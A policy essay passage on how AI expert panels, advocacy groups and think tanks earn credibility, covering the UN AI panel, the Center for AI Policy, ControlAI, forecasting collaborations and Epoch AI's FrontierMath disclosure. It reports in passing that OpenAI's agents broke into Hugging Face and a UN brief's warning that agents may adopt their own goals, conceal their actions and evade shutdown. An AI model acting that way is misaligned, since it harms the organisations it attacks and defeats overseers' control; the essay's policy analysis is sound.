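The UN panel first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. In September, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it issued a brief on the break-in. The IPCC could not have responded that quickly. But briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, and this one came out in an "advance unedited version".

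The panel describes its July report as a "broad consensus" that no member is expected to endorse in full. It lists subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, such as whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies. But a gap in the evidence is different from a dispute between members, and the panel doesn't say which members disagreed or about what. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement, which they would expect among forty experts from different fields and regions.

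Consensus wording can hide wide disagreement. Suppose 30 members put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and 10 put it at 10%. All 40 could sign the panel's sentence that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The aide would learn from it only that catastrophe is possible, which he already believed. An average would be little better, because none of the 40 holds the resulting figure of about 2.6%. He would learn much more from an anonymous list of the members' estimates, and members who fear their governments or employers could still be candid.

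The stronger charge is that a panel can recommend things while claiming not to. The clearest example is in the July report's governance section. The panel writes that the world needs more sustained talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and that a "United Nations-based platform" is "one promising option" for hosting them. It calls each of the other venues it mentions, such as the AI summits and the OECD, "partial and ad hoc". The suggestion may be sensible, but it comes from a UN panel, so an official should read it like any organization's case for expanding its own role.

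The secretariat makes this more awkward. Oweke reports that member states didn't want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, yet that office coordinates it and has its own policy aims. The UN says the secretariat doesn't direct the panel's scientific work, and the staff who help with drafting are accountable to the panel on substance.

The September brief also strains the rule against prescribing policy, but in a different way. In the UN's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel calls it a "grave concern" that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions, and says the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". Panel member Qinghua Lu adds that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN's own news service ran the story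 under the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026), so the panel appeared in the news as calling for action.

This seems less serious than the passage about a UN platform. Almost everyone wants AI agents to be safer, and "stronger safeguards" leaves open whether a government should choose licensing, audits or liability. The panel also said explicitly that it was not predicting a severe loss of control.

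Other critics find hidden choices in the panel's definitions and topics. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it, which could make it harder to hold them responsible. He thinks the panel was trying to be neutral. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, says that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity already involves political assumptions. He thinks the panel assumes that AI should spread quickly to poorer countries, although this would make them more dependent on a few large companies.

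These criticisms are fair, but any report on AI would face a version of them. Tucker and colleagues make the more practical complaint that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of harms from existing systems, that this matches the research interests of some prominent members, and that the panel never explains how it ranked its topics. The panel did give space to children, mental health and neglected languages, so its emphasis is debatable. The panel could answer the complaint about method by publishing the topics it considered and its reasons for choosing among them.

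### The dispute over the panel's ties

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called the panel "fully independent" when he introduced the July report, according to the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Tucker and colleagues replied a week later that the panel hadn't shown this. The report named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and it included no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these omissions were "not evidence of capture".

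The argument grew more heated after the brief on OpenAI. On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts".

At least one tie of this general kind was already public. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he launched in 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI a large grant in 2017, when OpenAI was a small non-profit.

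Such ties don't predict the brief's conclusions very well. Someone protecting a donor's interest in OpenAI would probably not have signed a warning that its agents show a deeper problem with how companies train AI. A donor with a stake in Anthropic might welcome criticism of a rival, but the panel criticized training methods in general, which would include Anthropic's. Bengio's work at LawZero is a more plausible source of bias. LawZero is developing AI that doesn't act as an agent, so a finding that agents are hard to control supports the case for its research. But he may have founded LawZero because he already believed agents are hard to control, and that belief would also explain why he supported the finding.

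The UN asks members to declare their interests because it expects some of them to have conflicts, and a member can acknowledge a conflict without admitting bias. The UN quoted Guterres as telling the new panel that conflict-of-interest safeguards would help to keep its advice "impartial and trusted". But if the declarations stay private, outsiders can't tell which ties the UN knew about or what it did about them. Readers who had heard that the panel was "fully independent" then learned about conflicts from a newspaper, and a surprise like that can further reduce trust, as it did for *Nature*.

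Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish every member's interests and set up a standing committee that can ask members to stay out of particular work. Recusal should be easier on a panel this large than in a small think tank. If the committee thought a co-chair's ties mattered for a brief on OpenAI, 39 other members could write and present it. Disclosure also takes little space. Their own article ends with a short note that one of the five researchers sat on the UN body that proposed the panel, and the editor adds that the website has received money from Omidyar, one of the panel's donors.

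### How the three compare

| | International AI Safety Report | California working group | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the experts** | Governments nominate advisers, while the chair and writers control the text | The governor chose the leaders | The Secretary-General proposed members and the General Assembly appointed them |
| **Main doubt about independence** | The chair campaigns for strict limits on AI | One leader ran an AI company | Members' ties are undisclosed to the public, and some work for AI companies |
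| **Time to first report** | About 6 months for the interim version, 14 for the full one | Under 6 months for the draft, under 9 for the final version | About 4 months from its first meeting |
| **Traceable effect** | Later panels use its evidence and vocabulary | Several principles appear in a state law | None on legislation so far |

None of the three was especially slow. Bengio's team also published two shorter updates in late 2025 because a yearly report couldn't keep up with the technology. An aide with a Friday deadline can't commission a panel, but he can read an existing report. Its age will be a problem, since a report from February 2026 can't cover the break-in that July.

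The three are also less independent of one another than they look. Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the third. The California group drew on his report, and the UN panel's July report uses the phrase "evidence dilemma" from his report for the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. An official who finds all three in agreement shouldn't count them as three separate opinions.

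The California group had by far the clearest effect on law, and it also came closest to making recommendations. This may not explain its effect, because the group advised a governor who had already promised to act, while the UN panel advises nearly 200 governments with little in common. But a legislator can turn "developers should report incidents" into a clause of a bill much more easily than "evidence on governance instruments remains thin".

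In Pielke's terms, the safety report and the UN panel are mostly science arbiters. They tell officials what AI systems can do and how strong the evidence is, but they don't compare licensing, audits, liability and incident reporting, or explain which beliefs would lead someone to favour each. Their rules would allow such a comparison, since comparing options isn't the same as prescribing one. The aide could use their reports to check the analyst's factual claims about AI, but he would still need someone to compare the policies.

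## The case for advocating openly

Expert panels rarely turn their findings into a bill or persuade legislators to vote for one. Jason Green-Lowe, a former product-safety lawyer, thinks that far too few people who worry about AI do this work. He ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that openly lobbied Congress from 2023 until its money ran out in 2025. That year he made his case in a series of seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. The first post was partly an appeal for donations to CAIP, so he had an interest in the conclusion, which he didn't hide.

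### Green-Lowe's argument

Green-Lowe claims that good policy ideas don't spread by themselves. He estimates that a typical congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so a paper on a think tank's website will probably never reach an aide. He lists "orphaned" proposals that nobody has worked out in detail or promoted to politicians.

He then argues that the main obstacle is incentives rather than ignorance. A company that releases a model early keeps most of the profit, while the public bears most of the harm if something goes wrong. More research won't change those incentives, but a law could, and passing one takes political pressure.

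Green-Lowe ranks activities by how many steps they are from a decision. Passing a law is zero steps away, lobbying for it is one, drafting it is two, commenting on someone else's draft is three, and general research on AI governance is four. Work further from the decision is useful only if somebody closer picks it up. He compares research to surveying a building site, where one surveyor is a great help to a thousand builders but two builders don't need one full-time.

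He also thinks time is short. In May 2025 he calculated that even a bill with massive support wouldn't produce working rules until about October 2027, and he expected it to take until 2030 without that support. Some forecasters expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before then.

Green-Lowe's own experience doesn't fit the claim about ignorance very well. He met staff in congressional offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers, and an official who wanted help explaining what a data centre is. A science arbiter could have answered these questions without recommending anything. Green-Lowe is right that somebody has to go and talk to these offices, but an honest broker can do that too. On his scale, a memo comparing five policy options is three steps from a law, yet the Senate aide has asked for such a memo and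 will read it this week.

The building-site comparison also works only if the plans are sound. If licensing might do more harm than good, hiring more people to promote it could make things worse. Green-Lowe answers that modest rules are clearly better than none. He estimates that CAIP's proposals would cost the government $60 million a year and companies about $1 billion. If the proposals had a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life is valued at $1 million, the expected benefit would be $1 trillion.

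The aide thinks licensing would cut the risk by only 0.01 percentage points. The same formula still gives a benefit of $100 billion, against costs of about $16 billion over 15 years. To reject licensing, he would have to think either that a catastrophe would kill far fewer people or that Green-Lowe's cost estimate is much too low, perhaps because it leaves out the cost of delaying AI's benefits, and both are questions for research.

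### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers in the United States and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He used organizations' websites and LinkedIn, and sorted people mainly by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or engagement as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organization does.

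He left out technical safety researchers, government employees, most professors, and people who want to leave AI decisions entirely to companies. He also left out CAIP's own staff, Epoch AI, and researchers based in Britain. The table shows how some of these choices affect the ratio.

| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Green-Lowe's figures** | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
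| **With CAIP's 10 staff as advocates** | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| **With Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers** | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| **With 64 researchers at three British organizations** | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| **With a quarter of the researchers moved to advocacy** | 151.9 | 106.4 | 1.4 |

The ratio depends most on how Green-Lowe classified people whose jobs mix research and persuasion. The analyst writing for the Senate committee would count as a researcher even if she spent the week arguing for licensing. He allowed for this by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals, which lowers the ratio only to about 2.8. But he had no measurements of how they spend their time. Readers can't easily check his judgements because he kept his list of names private, although he offered to show it to some people who asked.

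Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show that the field has too many researchers, because companies, federal agencies and foreign governments can use the same research as the 56 advocates.

### What happened to the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. In its launch statement, CAIP said it wanted the US government to have a "stop button for AI". It proposed a federal authority that would license advanced systems, monitor hardware, and be able to shut down frontier development in an emergency. It also said it was telling policymakers explicitly that it was making these proposals because of the risk of extinction.

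CAIP published a full model bill in April 2024 and revised it a year later to rely more on private auditors, which it hoped Republicans would prefer. It reported 406 meetings with congressional offices in about two years, fewer than one for each of the 535 members of Congress. It said that three offices had accepted its changes to their AI bills, but it wouldn't name them, and none of the bills passed. CAIP was also the only group listed as endorsing a bill to help stop terrorists from ordering dangerous DNA, which suggests that advocates were scarce on at least some subjects.

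In 2024, several donors gave CAIP six-figure sums after half-hour calls. By May 2025, it had ten staff, a budget of $1.6 million a year and $150,000 left. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and several other funders had turned it down, and it closed.

Green-Lowe blames the funders. He says they mostly employ academic researchers, who underestimate the value of politics, and that they judge applications too informally. A former colleague at first held a similar view, but moved away from it after talking to people who knew the funders. They told him that CAIP had hired too quickly and put people in the wrong jobs. Its staff had also disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. A sceptical reader of Green-Lowe's appeal added that when every major funder says no, they usually have a reason they don't want to give in public.

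The critics' explanation is at least partly right, because other advocacy groups did find money. Open Philanthropy made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on a wider range of AI issues. But that group was less blunt than CAIP about extinction, so funders may have been avoiding CAIP's message as well as its management. The colleague estimated that direct advocacy gets 1% to 15% of spending on AI safety. Tax law explains some of this, since CAIP was a 501(c)(4) and foundations can't freely pay for lobbying.

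CAIP had planned to have a bill and friendly contacts ready for when a crisis made Congress want to act. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about a year after CAIP closed.

### ControlAI and the superintelligence bills

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, states its position so clearly that readers are unlikely to mistake it for an honest broker. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's Andrea Miotti says that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat and that governments must prohibit superintelligence worldwide.

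On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted the bill. The bill would outlaw any AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can displace or get around the authorities. It would also restrict "precursors", the resources someone could use to build such a system.

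*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links this bill and a similar American one, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, to fears about AI systems escaping human control. ControlAI's part in the American bill is less clear. Miotti says his group shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties, but that draft would let other AI development continue. As Mondaq describes it, the Sanders–Casar bill would also pause AI development more generally until the country has safety rules, so it doesn't look like a copy.

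When Miotti describes the British bill in his article, he credits Sobel and mentions cross-party support, but doesn't say in that passage that ControlAI drafted it. Outside groups often draft bills, as the sponsors of SB 1047 helped to do, and ControlAI doesn't conceal what it wants, so this isn't stealth advocacy. But without the words "which we drafted", a reader could take the bill as a sign that MPs had reached Miotti's conclusion on their own.

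*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, and that the government had replied that it was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said the bill would have its second reading on 13 November but was unlikely to get much further. Bills that individual MPs introduce without government backing, like this one, rarely become law, and MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue.

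The support was still notable. In 2025 CAIP had avoided asking Congress for a ban because staffers responded to the idea with blank stares and soon ended the meeting. The countries differ, and the Hugging Face break-in probably did more to change minds than any campaign. But an advocate who asks only for what officials will accept today may be too cautious a year later.

Burnham's own language also became stronger. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he told a committee of lawmakers that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20. He cited evidence of the danger from the government's AI Security Institute. The campaign may have made him more willing to speak, but its influence is hard to separate from the institute's.

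### What advocacy can damage

Advocacy can make an issue partisan. People worried about AI safety got some of the measures they wanted from the Biden administration, and many Republicans then opposed those measures partly because Biden had adopted them. If AI safety becomes one party's cause, it could suffer setbacks whenever the other party wins an election.

Green-Lowe thinks the Republican opposition is weak. He says the mistake was to rely on an executive order, which needs only one party's support, and he advises groups to endorse bills with sponsors from both. This is a reasonable answer, though such bills can be hard to find. Biden's order is also a poor argument for staying out of public campaigns, because RAND helped with it without campaigning for it, and it became partisan anyway.

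The commentator Anton Leicht, in *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, criticizes a different kind of partisanship. After Donald Trump's re-election, AI policy groups of all kinds began to say that their proposals would help America beat China. Leicht thinks officials noticed when a group was insincere about this. Officials who might once have treated such a group as fairly neutral experts then saw it as a political group that wasn't really on their side. Democrats may also remember this when they return to power.

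Leicht adds that people who borrow others' slogans can end up helping policies they dislike. The Trump administration talked about winning the AI race when it scrapped Biden-era limits on exporting computing power, although most frontier AI policy groups would have advised against scrapping them.

An open advocate who says the same thing to both parties avoids most of this criticism. CAIP's revised bill is a harder case, because CAIP rewrote it to appeal to Republicans. But the revision changed what the bill would do, and Leicht objects much less to real changes in policy than to new slogans. He also sees value in staying out of politics altogether, because officials may turn to an independent expert after a sudden shock.

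Successful advocacy can lock in a bad policy. Green-Lowe concentrates on Congress because it rarely repeals its own laws, but that also means a mistake could last for decades. His former colleague suggests that a law could expire unless Congress renews it. An expiry date would give opponents a second chance to defeat a good law, but that risk seems acceptable for an untested policy.

A failed campaign might do harm too, since legislators elsewhere could take California's rejection of SB 1047 as a sign that the case for AI safety laws is weak. Green-Lowe replies that people would also be suspicious if experts warned of disaster for years and never proposed a law. SB 53 suggests that the defeat didn't stop California from considering AI safety legislation again.

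Advocates can also embarrass researchers who share their cause. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, just over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

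A group that anyone can join has even less control over its reputation. In April 2026 police arrested a man after someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of the campaign group PauseAI, and the group condemned the attack.

Leicht told Transformer he worries that a clumsy popular movement could ruin what he thinks are AI safety's main strengths, its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will listen to whichever groups are organized, so it will leave out the concerns of people who avoid politics.

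Leicht and McCoy could both be right. Experiments on scientists who recommended policies or joined protests suggest that the damage depends a lot on how advocates behave.

### Dividing the work between organizations

Some organizations can advocate while others act as honest brokers, which provides the benefits of both roles. ControlAI can campaign for a ban, a university centre such as CSET can compare the alternatives, and the aide can listen to both. Pielke's framework allows for this, since he thinks a democracy needs all four roles. CAIP divided the work with other advocates in a similar way. It endorsed some moderate bills but left most of the advocacy for such bills to other groups, so that it could argue for the stronger measures they avoided.

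However, this division is less convincing if the organizations share a funder. Suppose one foundation is the main funder of both a group that campaigns for licensing and a think tank that compares licensing with its alternatives. If the think tank finds that outside audits would work better, it undermines a campaign that its own funder is paying for. An aide who knows about the funding may suspect that the two organizations are not independent of each other.

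Shared staff and advisers raise similar doubts. CAIP said in its launch statement that experts from other organizations advised it. These experts may have improved its bill, but if one of them later gave the aide a neutral comparison that included CAIP's licensing plan, he would want to know that the expert had advised CAIP.

Separate funders and staff would help, but the brokers might still share the advocates' beliefs about the risk.

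The division of labour also fails if the brokers conceal what they share with the advocates. Green-Lowe says that some groups focused on catastrophic risk present themselves as mainstream think tanks that cover many subjects, partly to avoid attacks. He thinks this is a mistake whether or not it works. Officials who believe the group is a general think tank have no particular reason to call it in an AI emergency, and those who see through the claim have a good reason not to trust it.

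A think tank can best show its independence by publishing something that hurts advocates who share its funder. Suppose one of those advocates was campaigning to ban superintelligence, and the think tank reported during the campaign that nobody could enforce the ban. If the think tank then kept its grant, officials would have much better reason to trust its other work.

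## How analysts protect the credibility of their work

Few think tanks get the chance to prove their independence by publishing something that hurts their funder's campaign. For an ordinary memo, analysts must rely on more modest habits and rules, each of which addresses only some of an aide's doubts.

### Separating findings, forecasts and values

The Senate aide may suspect the analyst of passing off her priorities as facts. To avoid this, the analyst can label each claim by type. The claim that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 is a finding. Her estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2040 is a forecast, and her view that reducing the risk justifies a burden on small developers is a value judgement. The INSEAD working paper *Why They Disagree* similarly sorts arguments about AI risk from Lex Fridman's podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises.

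Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) gives the example of a law that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Epoch AI might estimate how many developers the law would cover, and point out that officials would have to raise the threshold if they wanted to cover only a few. It would leave officials to decide whether the law should cover only a few.

However, an analyst can label every claim correctly and still mislead by choosing which findings to include. For example, an analyst who reports how many developers a law would burden, but not how many dangerous models it would miss, makes a high threshold for regulation look good. The opposite omission favors a low threshold.

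### Stating a view, and describing the views one opposes

The analyst can put her 10% estimate in the memo, along with how sure she is and how she reached it, so the aide doesn't have to learn about it from a podcast.

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasters' individual estimates, which shows readers how far they disagree. The project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years. Its forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI shares to keep his right to criticize the company. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives 2029 as Kokotajlo's median date for AI to automate coding fully, and the early 2030s as the median for his co-author Eli Lifland. Someone who knows only the title *AI 2027* would get the wrong idea of what either of them expects, because both dates are later than 2027.

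The aide may also wonder whether she has made the alternatives to licensing look weak. She could send her paragraph on each option to someone who supports that option and ask whether they would endorse what she wrote. Writing a paragraph they would endorse is harder than it sounds. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, write in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology that it is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another.

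Analysts who disagree can avoid caricaturing each other by writing an article together. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out what each camp expects, and both camps signed it. Such an article can still leave out points the two sides couldn't agree how to word, and it doesn't represent anyone outside the two camps.

### Asking critics to review the work

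Colleagues who share an analyst's assumptions may miss the same mistakes she does. An opponent has more reason to look for them, and the California Chamber of Commerce found one in SB 1047. An analyst estimating what licensing would cost small developers could ask a lawyer who represents them to check the estimate.

Review by a critic does less for an analyst's credibility if she picks a mild critic, or ignores his comments and prints his name anyway. A list of reviewers at the end of a report doesn't show what they objected to. An aide reading the report would learn more from one sentence on the main objection the author rejected than from ten names.

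### When sceptics and worried experts worked together

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together instead of reviewing each other's finished work. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events.

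Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried experts |
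|---|---|---|
| **Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start** | 0.10% | 25% |
| **Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end** | 0.12% | 20% |
| **AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100** | 90% | 88% |
| **Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years** | 30% | 40% |
| **Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future** | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups hardly persuaded each other. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, but three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

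Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap, because both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, though not perfectly. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the worried group's list, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

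The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert by only 1.2 percentage points, from 22.7 to 21.5.

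The study is still useful to an official because it shows where the two groups disagreed. Both expected very capable AI this century, but they differed on how soon it would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond. The sceptics also took the risk seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying called for the same policy response. People with very different forecasts might therefore support the same law.

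The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. The Hugging Face break-in was at least close to such a demonstration, so asking the same 22 people again would be an easy way to find out whether they meant it.

The study was small, and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, referred some of the worried experts who took part. If the medians were typical, it took about 1,200 hours of participants' time, which makes the method impractical for a memo due within days. The method may work better on other subjects. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, reports a psychological dispute in which the two camps did move closer. Psychologists can run an experiment to settle a dispute, which isn't possible for a forecast about 2100.

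### Scoring forecasts in public

Critics often complain that nobody will ever hold people who issue alarming forecasts to account. The AI Futures Project responded in early 2026 by grading its predictions for 2025 in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The group graded its less measurable predictions by its own judgement and thought most were on pace.

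The overall score depends a lot on how the graders combine the results. The 65% is an average across categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Both figures are higher because seven of the predictions are about computing power, which grew roughly as expected. The group chose the less flattering figure and explained why, which makes its score more believable.

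It also admitted a mistake in a graph it had published, which forecast the length of coding tasks AI would be able to complete. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the faulty graph showed, but 104% as fast as the group says its model implied. An outsider should check a correction that improves a group's own record, as this one did.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions also have to decide what to do when they revise their estimate of the starting point. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its prediction of how much AI speeds up research scored low partly because it had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. In a discussion at the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters said he hadn't been sure how to handle the revision and apologized for not making it clear.

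Outsiders can grade analysts' predictions. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a reader graded an essay that had predicted human-level AI by 2027. He rated three of its major predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, and left four undecided. He also said in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to adjust the standard later.

A hit rate means little unless readers know how hard the forecasts were. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half, and either figure could be good or bad. One remedy is to have many people forecast the same things, as in the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Participants expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the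 end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%, and they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. These results were mixed too, so the *AI 2027* team's mixed record wasn't unusual.

None of this says much about the analyst's 10%. If 2040 passes without a catastrophe, she will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the aide 99.9%. The result would favour his forecast by a ratio of only

0.999 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11.

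Fourteen years without a disaster would barely help anyone judge which of the forecasts was better, and if the analyst is right about the danger, nobody wants to wait for a disaster to confirm it. She has to make shorter-term forecasts that bear on the long-term one, but even then some of the most important claims are hard to score. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can yet grade whether a model has the goals its developers intended the way they can grade its performance on a benchmark.

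### How Epoch AI hid a funder and then made repairs

Organizations that publish measurements also need to correct mistakes in them and in what they have said about themselves. Epoch AI had to do both with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. The funding became public only in December, after OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. A contractor complained in the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

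Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and said the contract had prevented the organization from disclosing the funding earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the organization needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI publicly but could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, later admitted that it had told only those who asked.

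OpenAI also owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was setting aside. The contract let Epoch AI test any company's models and publish the results, so OpenAI couldn't suppress a bad score. But readers couldn't have known that one of the companies whose models were being tested had access to most of the answers.

In June 2025 Sevilla promised that Epoch AI would own its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them, tell every contributor who was paying, and name the funders on release. A year later, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in its FrontierMath benchmark and removed 12, together 42% of the total, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. It keeps a public list of the changes. The page also discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

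These repairs don't undo the original deal, and Sevilla has acknowledged that the access OpenAI had reduced confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models. Funders seem to have been more forgiving, since Coefficient gave Epoch AI $8.5 million three months after the apology. Epoch AI still works with OpenAI, but its *Support us* page now lists those projects, including a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data.

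### Rules for the whole organization

An aide may suspect that an employer told its analyst what to conclude. Some think tanks address this by taking no position as an institution, so that each author speaks only for herself. The Center for Global Development, which studies policy towards poorer countries, states in its publications, including *The “Triple Threat” Facing Think Tanks*, that it "does not take institutional positions". Epoch AI makes no policy recommendations as an organization, but encourages its staff to give their own opinions.

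A rule like this means little if everyone on the staff agrees, but what some of Epoch AI's staff did after leaving suggests that they didn't. One co-founder left to start Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, while Besiroglu and three colleagues left to start Mechanize, which aims to help AI automate work. An organisation that takes no position on policy can still have a financial interest. Epoch AI says it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, so it gains when those companies do well.

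Editorial independence means that funders can't change or block what an organization publishes. Before accepting a project, Epoch AI asks, "Will we have full editorial independence over publishable outputs?" That question is too narrow. Under the FrontierMath contract, Epoch AI could publish any result, but OpenAI controlled when Epoch AI could name it as the sponsor. A better rule would also prohibit any contract that lets a funder stay secret.

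Analysts can go further by refusing company money. The AI Now Institute says it "does not accept funding from corporate donors", including the technology companies it studies, and doesn't let its funders influence its findings. This addresses the suspicion that a company has bought the research. AI Now still isn't neutral and doesn't claim to be. It openly pushes for policies, and it sent Congress a statement on a bill in November 2026. Refusing company money also means giving up income that could support public work. Epoch AI, for example, uses the profits from commercial work to subsidize its public data.

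Written recusal rules set out when people should stay out of a piece of work, so that nobody has to decide during an argument. Under Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, a reporter with a significant conflict of interest, such as a spouse who works for an AI company, "will not be allowed to directly cover that company", but may write about its competitors if the article discloses the conflict.

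The policy's exception for competitors is a large one in this field. A reporter married to an Anthropic employee could write a damaging article about OpenAI, which might benefit Anthropic as much as a favorable article about Anthropic would. The policy also applies only to romantic and financial relationships, so it would not cover most of the social ties at METR that Gyges complained about. But a rule that covered every friendship would leave few people in AI policy able to write about anything.

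### What is known about whether these practices work

Nobody seems to have tested these practices on officials reading about AI. The evidence on trust comes from experiments on other topics, and the evidence on accuracy comes mostly from a few cases in which somebody found a mistake.

| Practice | Does it raise trust? | Does it make the work more accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusing company money** | Probably with some readers. American doctors trusted company-funded trials less, but French doctors barely reacted | Untested |
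| **No house position** | Perhaps. Canadian officials trusted sources less if they seemed ideological | Untested |
| **Stating one's own view** | It may cost little. A climate scientist lost credibility noticeably for only one of three demands | Untested |
| **Review by critics** | Untested | It can. An opponent found a real mistake in SB 1047 |
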